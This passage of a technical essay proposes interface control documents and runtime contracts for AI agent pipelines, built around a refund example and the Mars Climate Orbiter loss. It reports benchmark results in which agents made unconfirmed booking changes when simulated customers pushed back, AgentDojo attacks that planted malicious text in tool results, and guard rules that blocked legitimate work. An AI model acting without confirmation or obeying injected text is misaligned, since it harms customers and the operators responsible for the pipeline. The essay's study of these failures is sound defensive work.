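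For a software boundary, the manual's list includes the communication protocol, the format and timing of the data, the definition of each data element, the sequence of operations, and the procedures for detecting and recovering from errors. ECSS (2015), the European standard for managing interfaces on space projects, also requires units of measure, tolerances, limits on use, and a rule for which document takes precedence when two conflict. Together the two lists cover form, meaning, order and some effects. Neither has much on who may send a request or what someone has already checked, so an ICD for the refund pipeline needs extra lines for authority and evidence.

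An ICD also records missing interface information, which Lalli and colleagues call a "void". The engineers set rough bounds on the missing value and schedule a date for settling it. For example, the payment supplier may not have decided how long it will keep idempotency keys. The two companies could agree on "at least 24 hours, exact figure due by 1 March". The shop would then know that retries within 24 hours are safe in the meantime. A tool description would normally leave out the undecided value altogether.

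### Approval, changes and tests

The owners of both sides of an interface approve the technical content of its ICD. Lalli and colleagues recommend that a custodian with no stake in either side keep the document and mediate disputes. NASA's *Interface Management*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes a working group with members from each side. If an interface needs approval from all sides, the approval must be unanimous. The group also records why it accepted or refused a change and what it assumed, which helps when someone proposes the same change later.

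Control tightens as a project advances. In the European standard, the document goes through three stages:

1. Each supplier describes its own side, and the customer combines the descriptions into a preliminary ICD.
2. The customer formally issues a "controlled" ICD. Anyone who wants a change writes a change request, which lists what to add, delete or modify, when the change takes effect and how urgent it is. Everyone involved must sign it.
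3. All parties sign a "frozen" ICD before manufacturing starts. From then on, each supplier must also work out how a change would affect its own product, and the customer must approve the resulting proposals.

Between issues, the valid agreement is the latest ICD plus all the signed change requests.

Testing also has three steps. The customer and supplier first check the ICD against the project's requirements. Each supplier then tests its own product against the ICD before delivery. Finally, the customer tests the products together.

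The last two steps, testing each component alone and testing them together, catch different mistakes. If the refund ICD required dollars, a test of the pricing agent alone would show it sending `4500` instead of `45.00`. If the ICD didn't mention units, that test would pass, but a joint test would show a refund of $4,500 instead of $45 leaving a test account.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 even though the project's interface document specified the correct units. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft from Colorado, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it from California. A week after the loss, JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) attributed it to a failure to recognise and correct an error in information transferred between the two teams.

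NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains the error. The orbiter controlled which way it pointed with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum. Small thrusters fired to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know the strength of every push. Ground software calculated this and wrote it to a file. The project's Software Interface Specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software wrote pound-force seconds.

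The file gave values in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. One pound-force second equals 4.45 newton-seconds, so the software underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter's asymmetrical solar array. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, but they dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators.

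Errors in the files' format delayed the discovery of an error in what their figures meant. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because they had several format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, the contractor e-mailed the navigators whenever the thrusters fired, and the navigators estimated the effects themselves. They could use the files from April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that something was wrong with the figures.

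The navigators had trouble finding the cause because they could directly measure only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The orbiter separately calculated its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. The board thought an early comparison with these data might have revealed the error, but the navigators didn't know the data existed until long after launch.

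They also raised the discrepancies by e-mail instead of filing an "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report, the project's formal procedure for tracking a problem until someone resolved it. Some team members didn't understand what the procedure was for.

On 15 September the team corrected the orbiter's course to make its first closest approach to Mars 226 km. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive at 80 km. The team discussed another correction but had not prepared for one, and kept to the original plan. A later reconstruction put the closest approach at 57 km. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error came to light two days later.

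The specification was correct, so a better one would not have saved the orbiter. The board found that the people who developed and tested the ground software hadn't used the specification properly, and that end-to-end testing of that software "did not appear to be accomplished". A test of the software alone could have caught the error if someone had compared its output with the specification, and so could an end-to-end test if someone had known how large the push should be.

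The board also listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators and poor training, but the missing test was the best opportunity to catch the error, since a test before launch doesn't depend on an overworked navigator spotting a small anomaly in flight. NASA's later case study, *Lost In Translation* (2009), makes the same point, quoting JPL's Tom Gavin: "People make errors. The problem here was not the error." For Gavin, the problem was that nobody had looked at the system from end to end and found the error.

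The same pattern seems to be common in spaceflight. In the board's second report, NASA (2000) drew on seven other failure investigations and traced most mission failures and serious errors to a breakdown in communication or a failure to follow existing processes. These findings don't show how many losses ICDs have prevented, because investigators rarely study missions that went well.

### An ICD entry for the refund

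For the orbiter's sister mission, the board recommended a table showing how the project would verify each requirement, including those in every ICD. The shop and its payment supplier can build this into the ICD itself by giving each line an owner and a test. The entry could begin with the administrative details that NASA's *Interface Requirements Document Outline* also puts first:

- **Boundary:** refund requests from the shop's pipeline to the payment tool, version 1.0
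- **Approval:** the shop's lead engineer and the supplier's integration engineer
- **Custodian:** the shop's accountant, who runs neither side's software
- **Precedence:** if this entry and the tool's description disagree, this entry applies
- **Changes:** both engineers sign, and both companies rerun the tests

The accountant isn't fully independent, since the shop pays them, but an outside custodian would be excessive for a small shop. The technical lines follow:

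| Kind | What the two sides agree | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | `order` and `idempotency_key` are text, `amount` is a number with at most two decimal places, and all three are required | Supplier | Omit or corrupt each field in turn, and confirm that the tool rejects the message |
| Meaning | `amount` is in US dollars, and the shop converts it from the cents in its order database | Shop | Run refunds of $45.00 and $45.50 through the whole pipeline, and compare the payouts with the original card charges |
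| Order | An approval for the same order and amount comes before the payment | Shop | Request a payment without an approval, then change the amount after one, and confirm that no money moves |
| Effects | One key leads to at most one payment, and the supplier keeps keys for [at least 24 hours, exact figure due by 1 March] | Supplier | Drop the reply after a payment, retry with the same key, and count the payments |
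| Authority | Only the shop's refund token may request a refund, up to the original charge | Supplier | Try $46 on a $45 order, then try another token |
| Evidence | The approver has checked both the customer's entitlement and the amount, and the supplier has checked neither | Shop | Submit an approval that doesn't cover the amount, and confirm that the pipeline stops |

The owner of a line is whoever has to fix it when the test fails. All the tests run on a test account.

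The "meaning" test is the one that would have caught the $4,500 refund. It runs from the price in the order database to the money arriving, so it covers the agent, the conversion and the tool. The second refund, of $45.50, tests for a conversion that drops the cents.

The "evidence" line is unusual because it records something the supplier does *not* do. The approver would have learned from it, before any software ran, that nobody else was checking the amount.

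### What agent systems have now

Developers of agent systems already write several documents that resemble ICDs. The most common are tool descriptions, which are closest to what the European standard calls an interface definition document, written and controlled by one supplier to describe its own side of the interface. An A2A agent card is similar. Both can help in drafting an ICD, but only the publisher has agreed to their contents.

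**Handoff runbooks.** A runbook is a written procedure for people who operate a system. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* advises companies to write runbooks for their five most important kinds of collaboration between agents. Each runbook specifies the format of the context package that one agent passes to another, the acceptance criteria and the expected outcome. The package contains the task, the work already done, relevant memory and the reason for the handoff. It also has a version number, so the receiving agent can reject a malformed package.

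AWS also says that an agent should pass a task to another agent if it lacks a capability, and to a person if it has low confidence, the stakes are high, or it has used up its retries. This is sensible for the shop's own agents. A runbook for the broken vase could make the payment method an acceptance criterion, so that the pricing agent would reject a summary that omitted it. But the guidance doesn't mention requiring both sides to approve changes or pass the same tests.

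In **specification-driven development**, people write a detailed specification and coding agents build the software from it. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes machine-readable specifications, links from each part of the design to a numbered requirement, and human approval between stages. These links would make it easier to find the code affected by a change to a line in the ICD. But the approach mainly governs development, and a model update can change the messages the pricing agent writes even if nobody has changed its specification.

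The closest match to an ICD comes from the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one contract for requests to instruments, computers and storage. Every request identifies the target, the capability, the interface version, the authenticated caller and the scope of the action. An approval applies to one target and one proposed change, and the software checks the approval again before acting. Results include their source, time and coverage. If the software can't identify a target, the request fails instead of letting the agent guess.

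The contract also divides responsibility between the agent and the service that carries out its actions. The agent may propose an action, but its own account can't authorise the action or prove that it finished. The service enforces permissions and reports what happened. A remembered approval doesn't count as a current one. These rules cover authority and evidence much better than the older space documents do.

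One of the facility's tool servers, BAIT MCP, shows why these matters need to be in writing. It lets agents read and set instrument devices through a queue. The server doesn't require human confirmation, because its makers expect the program that runs the agent to do so. If a team connects a program without that step, the agent can move hardware with no review. Its makers also assume that every command goes through the queue, so the server can't block a write that conflicts with an operator moving a motor by hand. Du and colleagues state both assumptions. An ICD would add an owner and a test for each, such as connecting every new program to a simulated motor and confirming that nothing moves before a person approves.

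| Document | Who controls it | What an ICD would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The tool's maker | A second owner, joint approval of changes, tests by both sides |
| A2A agent card | The agent's provider | The same, plus limits on what the agent may agree to |
| Handoff runbook | Usually one company | Approval by the owners of both agents, joint tests |
| Specification for coding agents | The development team | Rules for messages between running components |
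| Common contract for facilities | The facility and its services | Agreement by both sides before a change, a named owner and test for each assumption |

Versioning is fairly common, but joint ownership, joint approval and testing by both sides are mostly missing. Du and colleagues ask for reviewed releases and tested routines, but their common contract does not require the owners on both sides to agree to a change.

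Neither Du and colleagues nor AWS reports a trial of ICDs with AI agents. Du and colleagues draw on working systems at the facility, but the common contract is their recommendation, and their example of an investigation across several services is an illustration. The case for ICDs in agent pipelines therefore rests on experience with spacecraft and on reasoning from known failures. Researchers could test ICDs by planting the same mismatches in three sets of pipelines and counting how many reach the final output. The developers of one set would get an ICD with tests, those of the second would get only the tests, and those of the third would get neither. The tests-only group is needed because most of the benefit might come from the tests.

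### Documents that go out of date

People can end up relying on an ICD that nobody updates, as Parnas's colleagues did with a napkin. Lalli and colleagues called the government process of their time "very paper intensive" and found that the information needed to control an interface rarely made up more than half of an ICD. They generally preferred small documents, warning that a large one with many parties is hard to maintain. Splitting an interface across documents can also cause misunderstandings, however.

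The best reply is to make the tests executable. If the supplier switches `amount` to cents and nobody updates the ICD, the test of the $45 refund will produce a 45-cent refund and fail. The shop can run this test every night at almost no cost. An unused test would help no more than the orbiter's specification did, so the test should run automatically and a failure should block new releases.

Software can also generate the document from the code, which keeps the two in agreement but does not ensure that the code produces what the receiving software expects. A document generated from the orbiter's ground software would have accurately listed pound-force seconds. A navigator who read it might have noticed the problem, but the file would still have been wrong for the navigation software. It is safer for people to agree on the meaning of each field first, and for software to generate the schema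 and the tests from that agreement.

### Approval that slows change

Requiring two signatures for every change would seriously burden software that changes weekly. Space projects reduce the burden by using a lighter process until the design is nearly final and marking urgent requests. Lalli and colleagues also accept a less formal process for projects with few participants, but still want a formal document.

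The shop could require signatures only for changes to the six lines and let each side change everything else after rerunning the tests. A new model for the pricing agent or a reworded tool description would need tests but no signatures, since it leaves the agreement unchanged but may affect whether the agent follows it.

Joint approval is less realistic when the supplier has 10,000 customers, because it can't collect a signature from each of them. The European standard covers a similar case, off-the-shelf products, where the maker describes the interface and whoever builds the other side has to adapt to it. With such a supplier, the shop would keep its own ICD, based on the supplier's published description and the shop's own tests, and try to get a contract that requires advance notice of changes. It couldn't block changes, but it would still find out when something broke. I think full ICDs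 make most sense between the shop's own teams and with close partners such as the courier.

### Components that don't always do the same thing

A language model may follow an agreed rule 99 times and break it the hundredth time. An interface control document can't prevent this, but it can describe the variation, as engineers do for spacecraft parts. The European standard's reference list for interface data includes accuracy, uncertainty, permissible error, probability distributions and, for data connections, the rate at which bits arrive wrong.

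An ICD can set a similar limit for an agent. Suppose the ICD for handoffs between the shop's intake and pricing agents includes this line: "If the sale terms restrict the refund, the handoff includes the restriction in more than 99% of cases." To test it, the shop runs *n* past cases with known restrictions. If the true miss rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no misses would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The shop can accept the agent, with 95% confidence, after 299 cases without a miss. If it wants to allow one miss, it needs about 470 cases and has to decide this before it starts.

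Whether 99% is good enough depends on how often restrictions come up. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month and 5% have a restriction, a 1% miss rate means about one missed restriction every two months. Most shops could accept that for a $45 vase.

The comparison with spacecraft parts is limited because an agent's miss rate, unlike a bolt's tolerance, depends on the text it receives. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones, but the miss rate may rise sharply if a supplier phrases its sale terms differently or someone tries to mislead the agent. The shop would need to repeat the test after each change of model or prompt and keep checking a sample of live cases.

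A statistical limit is also wrong for some lines. The shop shouldn't accept 1% of refunds going out without an approval or exceeding the original charge. Du and colleagues advise treating an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller", and they want software or hardware outside the model to enforce safety limits. The payment tool should likewise reject a $46 refund on a $45 order, no matter how rarely the agent requests one.

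## Contracts checked while the pipeline runs

A runtime contract is a rule about a boundary that software checks while the pipeline runs. For example, a payment tool might reject a $46 refund on a $45 order. Tests before release cover only the cases someone thought of, but a runtime contract covers every live message and can stop a payment before the money moves. It can also stop a correct payment, and some systems that enforce these contracts do so often.

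### Comparing a handoff with the shop's records

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a program that checks each handoff message between agents before the next agent receives it. The program compares the message with an "anchor", a versioned record of what the workflow may do, including price limits, approved suppliers and required fields. The check uses no language model, so the same message, anchor and settings always produce the same verdict.

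For the broken vase, the shop's anchor might contain:

```json
{
  "anchor_version": 3,
  "order": "7731",
  "max_refund_usd": 45.00,
  "refund_method": "store_credit"
}
```

Suppose the pricing agent proposes to send 4500 to the customer's card. The check would go as follows:

1. The program confirms that the message has all its required fields and that the order number matches the one in earlier handoffs.
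2. It applies the business rules. The amount is above 45.00, and a card payment isn't store credit.
3. In "warn" mode it records both problems and lets the message through. In "intervene" mode it stops the workflow or sends the case to a person.

In Elina's own demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount to an invoice where the contract allows 10%, and Maat blocks the handoff. The message is well formed and its arithmetic is correct, so a check without the anchor would have passed it.

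### Maat's false alarms

Elina tested Maat in 522 trials on six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents. Each trial could include corrupted data that an agent would normally trust, such as a wrong discount or a changed patient identity. A program scored each run on a seven-item checklist.

The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved the score in all six workflows, by 2.9% to 26.5%. Elina then found that three of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run early, even if nothing was wrong. A manual review of all 94 halts found that 45 had stopped the planted error, 13 had stopped a real, unplanted error, and one was a legitimate request for help. The other 35 were false alarms.

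| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, leaving out unexplained halts | Change in score, counting them as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

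When the unexplained halts count as failed work, the guarded version scores below the unguarded one in four of the six workflows. (The scoring program's count of unexplained halts, 39, differs slightly from the 35 false alarms that Elina found by hand.)

The more relevant column depends on what happens after a halt. If a person reviews the case and releases it, a false alarm causes a delay, and the true effect lies between the two columns. If nobody reviews it, the customer gets nothing and the last column applies. The positive figures are also uncertain, because the hospital gain is based on only 9 pairs of runs and the insurance gain leaves out the scenarios in which the right answer was to deny the claim.

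All 35 false alarms came from faults in Maat or its settings. In 22 cases, Maat had carried over its record of failures from earlier trials and switched to its strictest level, which required a stated source for every value. It looked for sources in only one place in the message and missed the ones the agents had supplied. In 8 cases, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing data. In 4, it compared a correctly denied insurance claim with the payout for a valid one, and in the last, it read transaction counts as tax rates.

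Elina works for SynWe, which owns Maat. SynWe keeps the method for building Maat's rules private, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results. All the agents ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The correction goes against the company's interest, which makes the reported false alarms more credible than the reported gains. SynWe has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs through the new version, but it hasn't reported a new live run.

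### Offering only the permitted tools

Maat checks a message after an agent has written it. Concordat, an open-source Python library, instead removes forbidden tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses one. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, treats an agent as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them through defined actions. The machine is

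*P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*),

where *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state and *F* the set of final states. *δ*(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that action *a* can lead to from state *s*. If *δ* has no entry for an action in the current state, the agent can't take it.

The developer writes this machine by marking each tool with the state that permits it and the state that follows. For the refund it could look like this:

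| State | What the agent can call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `look_up_order` | Priced |
| Priced | `request_approval` | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Nothing, because a person decides | Approved or declined |
| Approved | `pay_refund` | Paid, or unknown after a timeout |
| Unknown | `list_refunds` | Paid, or back to approved |
| Paid or declined | Nothing | None |

Suppose the agent has priced the refund and the customer demands the money at once. The model's tool list contains only `request_approval`, so the model cannot choose a payment tool. If it writes a `pay_refund` call anyway, Concordat returns an error and does not run the tool.

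Concordat also checks the machine when the developer defines it. It rejects any machine with a state that the agent can't reach, or a state from which it can't reach a final state. If the shop forgot to say what follows "unknown", the machine would fail this check before any customer got stuck there. Another check covers agents derived from an existing one, and a "fast refund" version that skipped the approval would fail it.

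In Sikaroudi's first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the model's list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step.

### Customers who won't say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that has an airline's tools and written policy. The policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Concordat's machine had two working states, and the tools that change bookings were available only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

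With cooperative customers, neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back when the agent first asked for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
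| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Concordat was guaranteed to show zero violations, because the gate and the measurement used the same definition of customer confirmation. The useful finding is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

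The keyword test is also a weak measure of consent, because a reply of "Yes, but not that one" would unlock every tool that changes a booking. The shop's structured approval record would be safer.

Neither difference in task success was statistically significant, but the gate probably did lower success with Haiku. Of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, 11 ended with the Concordat agent transferring a frustrated customer to a member of staff. Sikaroudi then told the agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1, it transferred fewer customers than the standard agent (7 against 11), but the model had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the new instructions' effect.

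τ-bench itself missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still received full reward in 8 of them, because the bookings ended up as expected. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such results "corrupt success".

A developer could also tell the model which state the task is in. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared the options in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, using simulated projects where each step had to happen once and in the right order. With reasoning off, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of ten-step projects without a mistake when it had only the conversation to go on. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, a direct instruction at every turn to 84%, and software that refused forbidden steps to 98%. With reasoning on, the four figures were 80%, 80%, 88%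 and 95%, so a strong current model probably gains less from enforcement.

### Rules over a sequence of calls

Some rules depend on what has already happened in a run. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for sequences that end. Their system, ContrAgent, combines simple tests of each event with a few operators:

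- G *x* means that *x* is true at every step.
- F *x* means that *x* is true now or at some later step.
- *x* U *y* means that *y* eventually becomes true and *x* is true at every step until then.

Let *r* stand for "the agent calls `pay_refund`" and *a* for "a request for approval comes back approved". "No refund before approval" is then

(¬*r* U *a*) ∨ G ¬*r*.

The part before the "or" sign (∨) requires an approval, with no refund (¬*r*) before it. The part after the sign allows runs with no refund at all. Without this second part, every case the approver declined would count as a violation.

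Software can turn this formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads one event at a time. It needs three states: "waiting", "approved" and "violated". Here is one run of the refund pipeline:

| Event | State before | State after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Waiting | Waiting | The call runs |
| `pay_refund` for $45 | Waiting | Violated | The software blocks the call and returns to "waiting" |
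| `request_approval`, approved | Waiting | Approved | The call runs |
| `pay_refund` for $45 | Approved | Approved | The call runs |
| `pay_refund` for $45, with a new key | Approved | Approved | The call runs, and the customer has $90 |

The automaton applied the formula correctly, but the formula permits any number of refunds after one approval. The shop needs another rule, G(number of refunds ≤ 1), and a limit on the amount. If one agent handles several orders in a session, the rules must also compare order numbers. Otherwise, an approval for one order would allow payments on all of them.

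When ContrAgent blocks a call, it returns the name of the rule and, where possible, the missing step, so the agent can correct itself. *MENTOR* (2026), a similar system, returns the relevant passage of the company's manual along with a suggested call.

Rules about what must happen after an action are harder to enforce. Suppose the agent must send the customer a confirmation after every refund, written G(*r* → F *c*), where *r* is the refund and *c* is the confirmation. No single event breaks this rule while the session is open, because the agent could still send the confirmation. ContrAgent can remind the agent before the session ends, but the refund has already been paid by then. The shop should therefore require any essential step to happen before the refund.

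### ContrAgent's four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on one benchmark and applied it to recorded runs on three others:

| Benchmark | Measure | Comparison | With ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench, customer service in seven settings (live) | Permitted tasks completed | 91% with no rules | 90% |
| | Forbidden tasks blocked | 32% with no rules | 98% |
| AgentDojo, malicious text in tool results | Attacks that succeed | 18.0% with no defence | 5.3% |
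| R-Judge, 571 records of agent behaviour | Accuracy at spotting unsafe ones (F1) | 74.4% for GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | Tasks that Claude 3.7 passed in all four attempts | 25% to 60%, judged by outcome | 0%, if the agent must also follow every rule |

SOPBench provides the best evidence, because the agent could respond when ContrAgent blocked a call. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench suits this method well, though, because it supplies the rules as explicit conditions and thresholds.

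The AgentDojo figure is probably too favourable. ContrAgent took part of its list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, and an organisation using it in practice would have no such list. A version that learned from the recorded attacks let only 1.7% succeed, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a check on tool calls could not have stopped them.

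On τ²-bench, the 0% comes mostly from one minor rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 scores 59% for retail, 26% for airlines and 19% for telecoms, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% when only the outcome is scored. The gap is much smaller, but still real for airlines and telecoms.

Two of the three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

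### Who writes the rules and what they can reach

| | Maat | Concordat | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Whoever sets up the anchor | The agent's developer, in the code | A language model drafts them and people review them |
| Assumptions it can check | Form, authority (limits), some meaning (identities and amounts that must stay the same), some evidence (a stated source) | Form, order, authority (steps reserved for people), some effects (no second payment) | Order, authority (permissions and limits), some effects (counts), some meaning (values that must match) |
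| What a false alarm does | Stops the workflow or sends it to a person | Leaves the agent without a tool it needs | Rejects one call, with a reason |

Evidence is the hardest kind to check, since none of the three systems can detect whether an approver compared the amounts. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which also uses temporal logic, can test whether everything an answer names appears in an earlier tool result. A similar rule would catch a pricing agent that made up an order price, but not one that copied the price of the wrong order.

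Language models often draft rules that don't work. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn two written customer-service policies into rules for blocking tool calls. Structural faults appeared in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. The equivalent mistake in the refund pipeline would be a rule that blocks every tool, including `request_approval`, before approval. A stronger model produced some of the same faults.

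A program can find these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it can't determine whether a rule has the right meaning. In a telecoms test, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations, this rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

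People make such mistakes too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote checks by hand for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. With four of these checks in place, gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%. A check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call and accounted for nearly all of the gain. Another, on baggage, was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, which an average over all the checks would have hidden.

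### Rules that are wrong every time

A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same input, so a mistake in its rule recurs whenever that input does. Suppose the shop adds the rule "the refund must not exceed the order price" and the check reads the price from the order database. That database stores prices in cents, so the check compares 4500 with 4500 and passes the $4,500 refund on a $45 order. It will also pass every other refund that is a hundred times too large, and the shop's logs will record each one as checked. The shop should take the limit from the card charge instead.

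Information about the current state can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record their software used to decide which steps to refuse. With about 0.8 errors per project, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%, and with about 1.9 it fell to 41%. In a separate test of free-text reminders, a model had to judge whether a task was due. A small agent did worse when that judgement was enforced (55%) than when it had no help (63%).

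Even a check that rarely stops correct work can raise many false alarms. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, 50 of them wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones but also stops 2% of the correct ones. It will stop 45 wrong refunds and 19 correct ones, so 30% of its alarms are false. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take about three hours of staff time, which is worthwhile if some of the wrong refunds are for $4,500. If the agents improve until only 5 refunds are wrong, the same check will stop 4 or 5 wrong refunds and 20 correct ones. More than 80% of its alarms will then be false, and staff may start dismissing them out of habit, just as they can start approving requests out of habit.

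Elina recommends running a new anchor in warn mode first, so the shop can see what a rule would have stopped without delaying any customers. Rules that never raise an alarm also need testing, because they may be reading the wrong field. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based system for controlling tools, recommends having someone other than the rules' author write test scenarios. It also recommends mutation testing, in which developers deliberately break a rule to see whether any test fails. The shop could change "must not exceed" to "must exceed" and run its tests. If they all still pass, they don't test that rule.

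### Checks by a language model

A language model can also judge whether a proposed call follows the policy. It can check conditions that are hard to express in code, such as whether a customer's photo shows a broken vase. But its verdicts can vary, and each one takes time and money.

Studies disagree about whether fixed rules or model-based judges block more legitimate work. On SOPBench, a judge blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, as ContrAgent did, but only 24% of permitted tasks succeeded. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, found the opposite on the airline tasks in τ²-bench with GPT-5.4:

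| Check | Permitted changes completed | Tasks passed where the agent had to refuse a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 86.5% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 21.2% | 96.9% |
| PolicyGuard (model-based) | 44.2% | 100% |
| PolicyGuide (model-based) | 58.7% | 97.9% |

The difference may come from the policies, since SOPBench supplies explicit conditions, while someone has to translate the airline's prose into code. Kang and colleagues' judges, both of which they developed themselves, also tell the agent which step is missing, and PolicyGuide does so before the agent attempts a change. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, which matters more for a $5 refund than for a $500 one.

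*NOMOS* gives a closer comparison because the agent and tasks were the same. The agent had similar success rates with fixed rules and with a judge modelled on PolicyGuard, and the difference was not significant. The judge made the average conversation 74% longer and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. A smaller local model acting as judge did significantly worse than the rules.

Judges also make mistakes about plain facts. Yu and colleagues had a hand-written set of rules and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same calls, then examined 77 disagreements. In 30 of them, the records showed that Claude was wrong, as when it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The rules were wrong in 3. Another 43 depended on how to read the policy, mostly on whether one "yes" could cover several changes, and one remained unresolved. Fixed rules don't settle these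 questions of interpretation either, because they apply whichever reading their author chose.

The shop should therefore use code to check amounts, deadlines, order numbers and the sequence of steps, and a model to check photos and free text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a rejection by code should override an approval by a model, "never the reverse". That is sensible for a $4,500 payment on a $45 order. But 35 of Maat's 94 halts were false alarms, and under this rule no model could have released them. Staff should be able to release a halted refund after comparing it with the card charge, and should report the faulty check so that someone fixes it.

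## Compositional verification

A runtime check can block a bad refund, but only after an agent has requested it. Compositional verification tries to prove, before the system runs, that every run will have some property, using only the guarantees given for each part. The shop could then replace its pricing agent and recheck that agent's guarantees without analysing the whole pipeline again. The mathematics is well developed, but a proof needs reliable guarantees to start from, and those are hard to obtain for a language model.

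### Assume-guarantee contracts

Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out the standard theory. A behaviour is a complete record of one run, which for a refund includes the order, every message, the approval and the payout. A component *M* is the set of behaviours it can produce. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (*A*, *G*). *A* is the set of behaviours in which the component's surroundings provide what it needs, and *G* is the set in which the component delivers what it promises. *M* implements the contract if

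*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*.

In words, every behaviour of *M* either satisfies the guarantee or breaks the assumption. The guarantee need not hold once the assumption has failed, just as Meyer's courier has no obligation for an overweight package. A contract is in saturated form when *G* contains every behaviour outside *A*, and so already includes this exemption. Any contract can be put in this form without changing which components implement it, and the formulas below apply only to contracts in this form.

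One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

*A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂.

Suppose the payment supplier promises to pay within a day. A new version that pays within an hour refines the old contract, so any proof that used the old one still holds. A version that also requires a `currency` field doesn't refine the old contract, because it assumes more about its callers.

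Two components together have the contract

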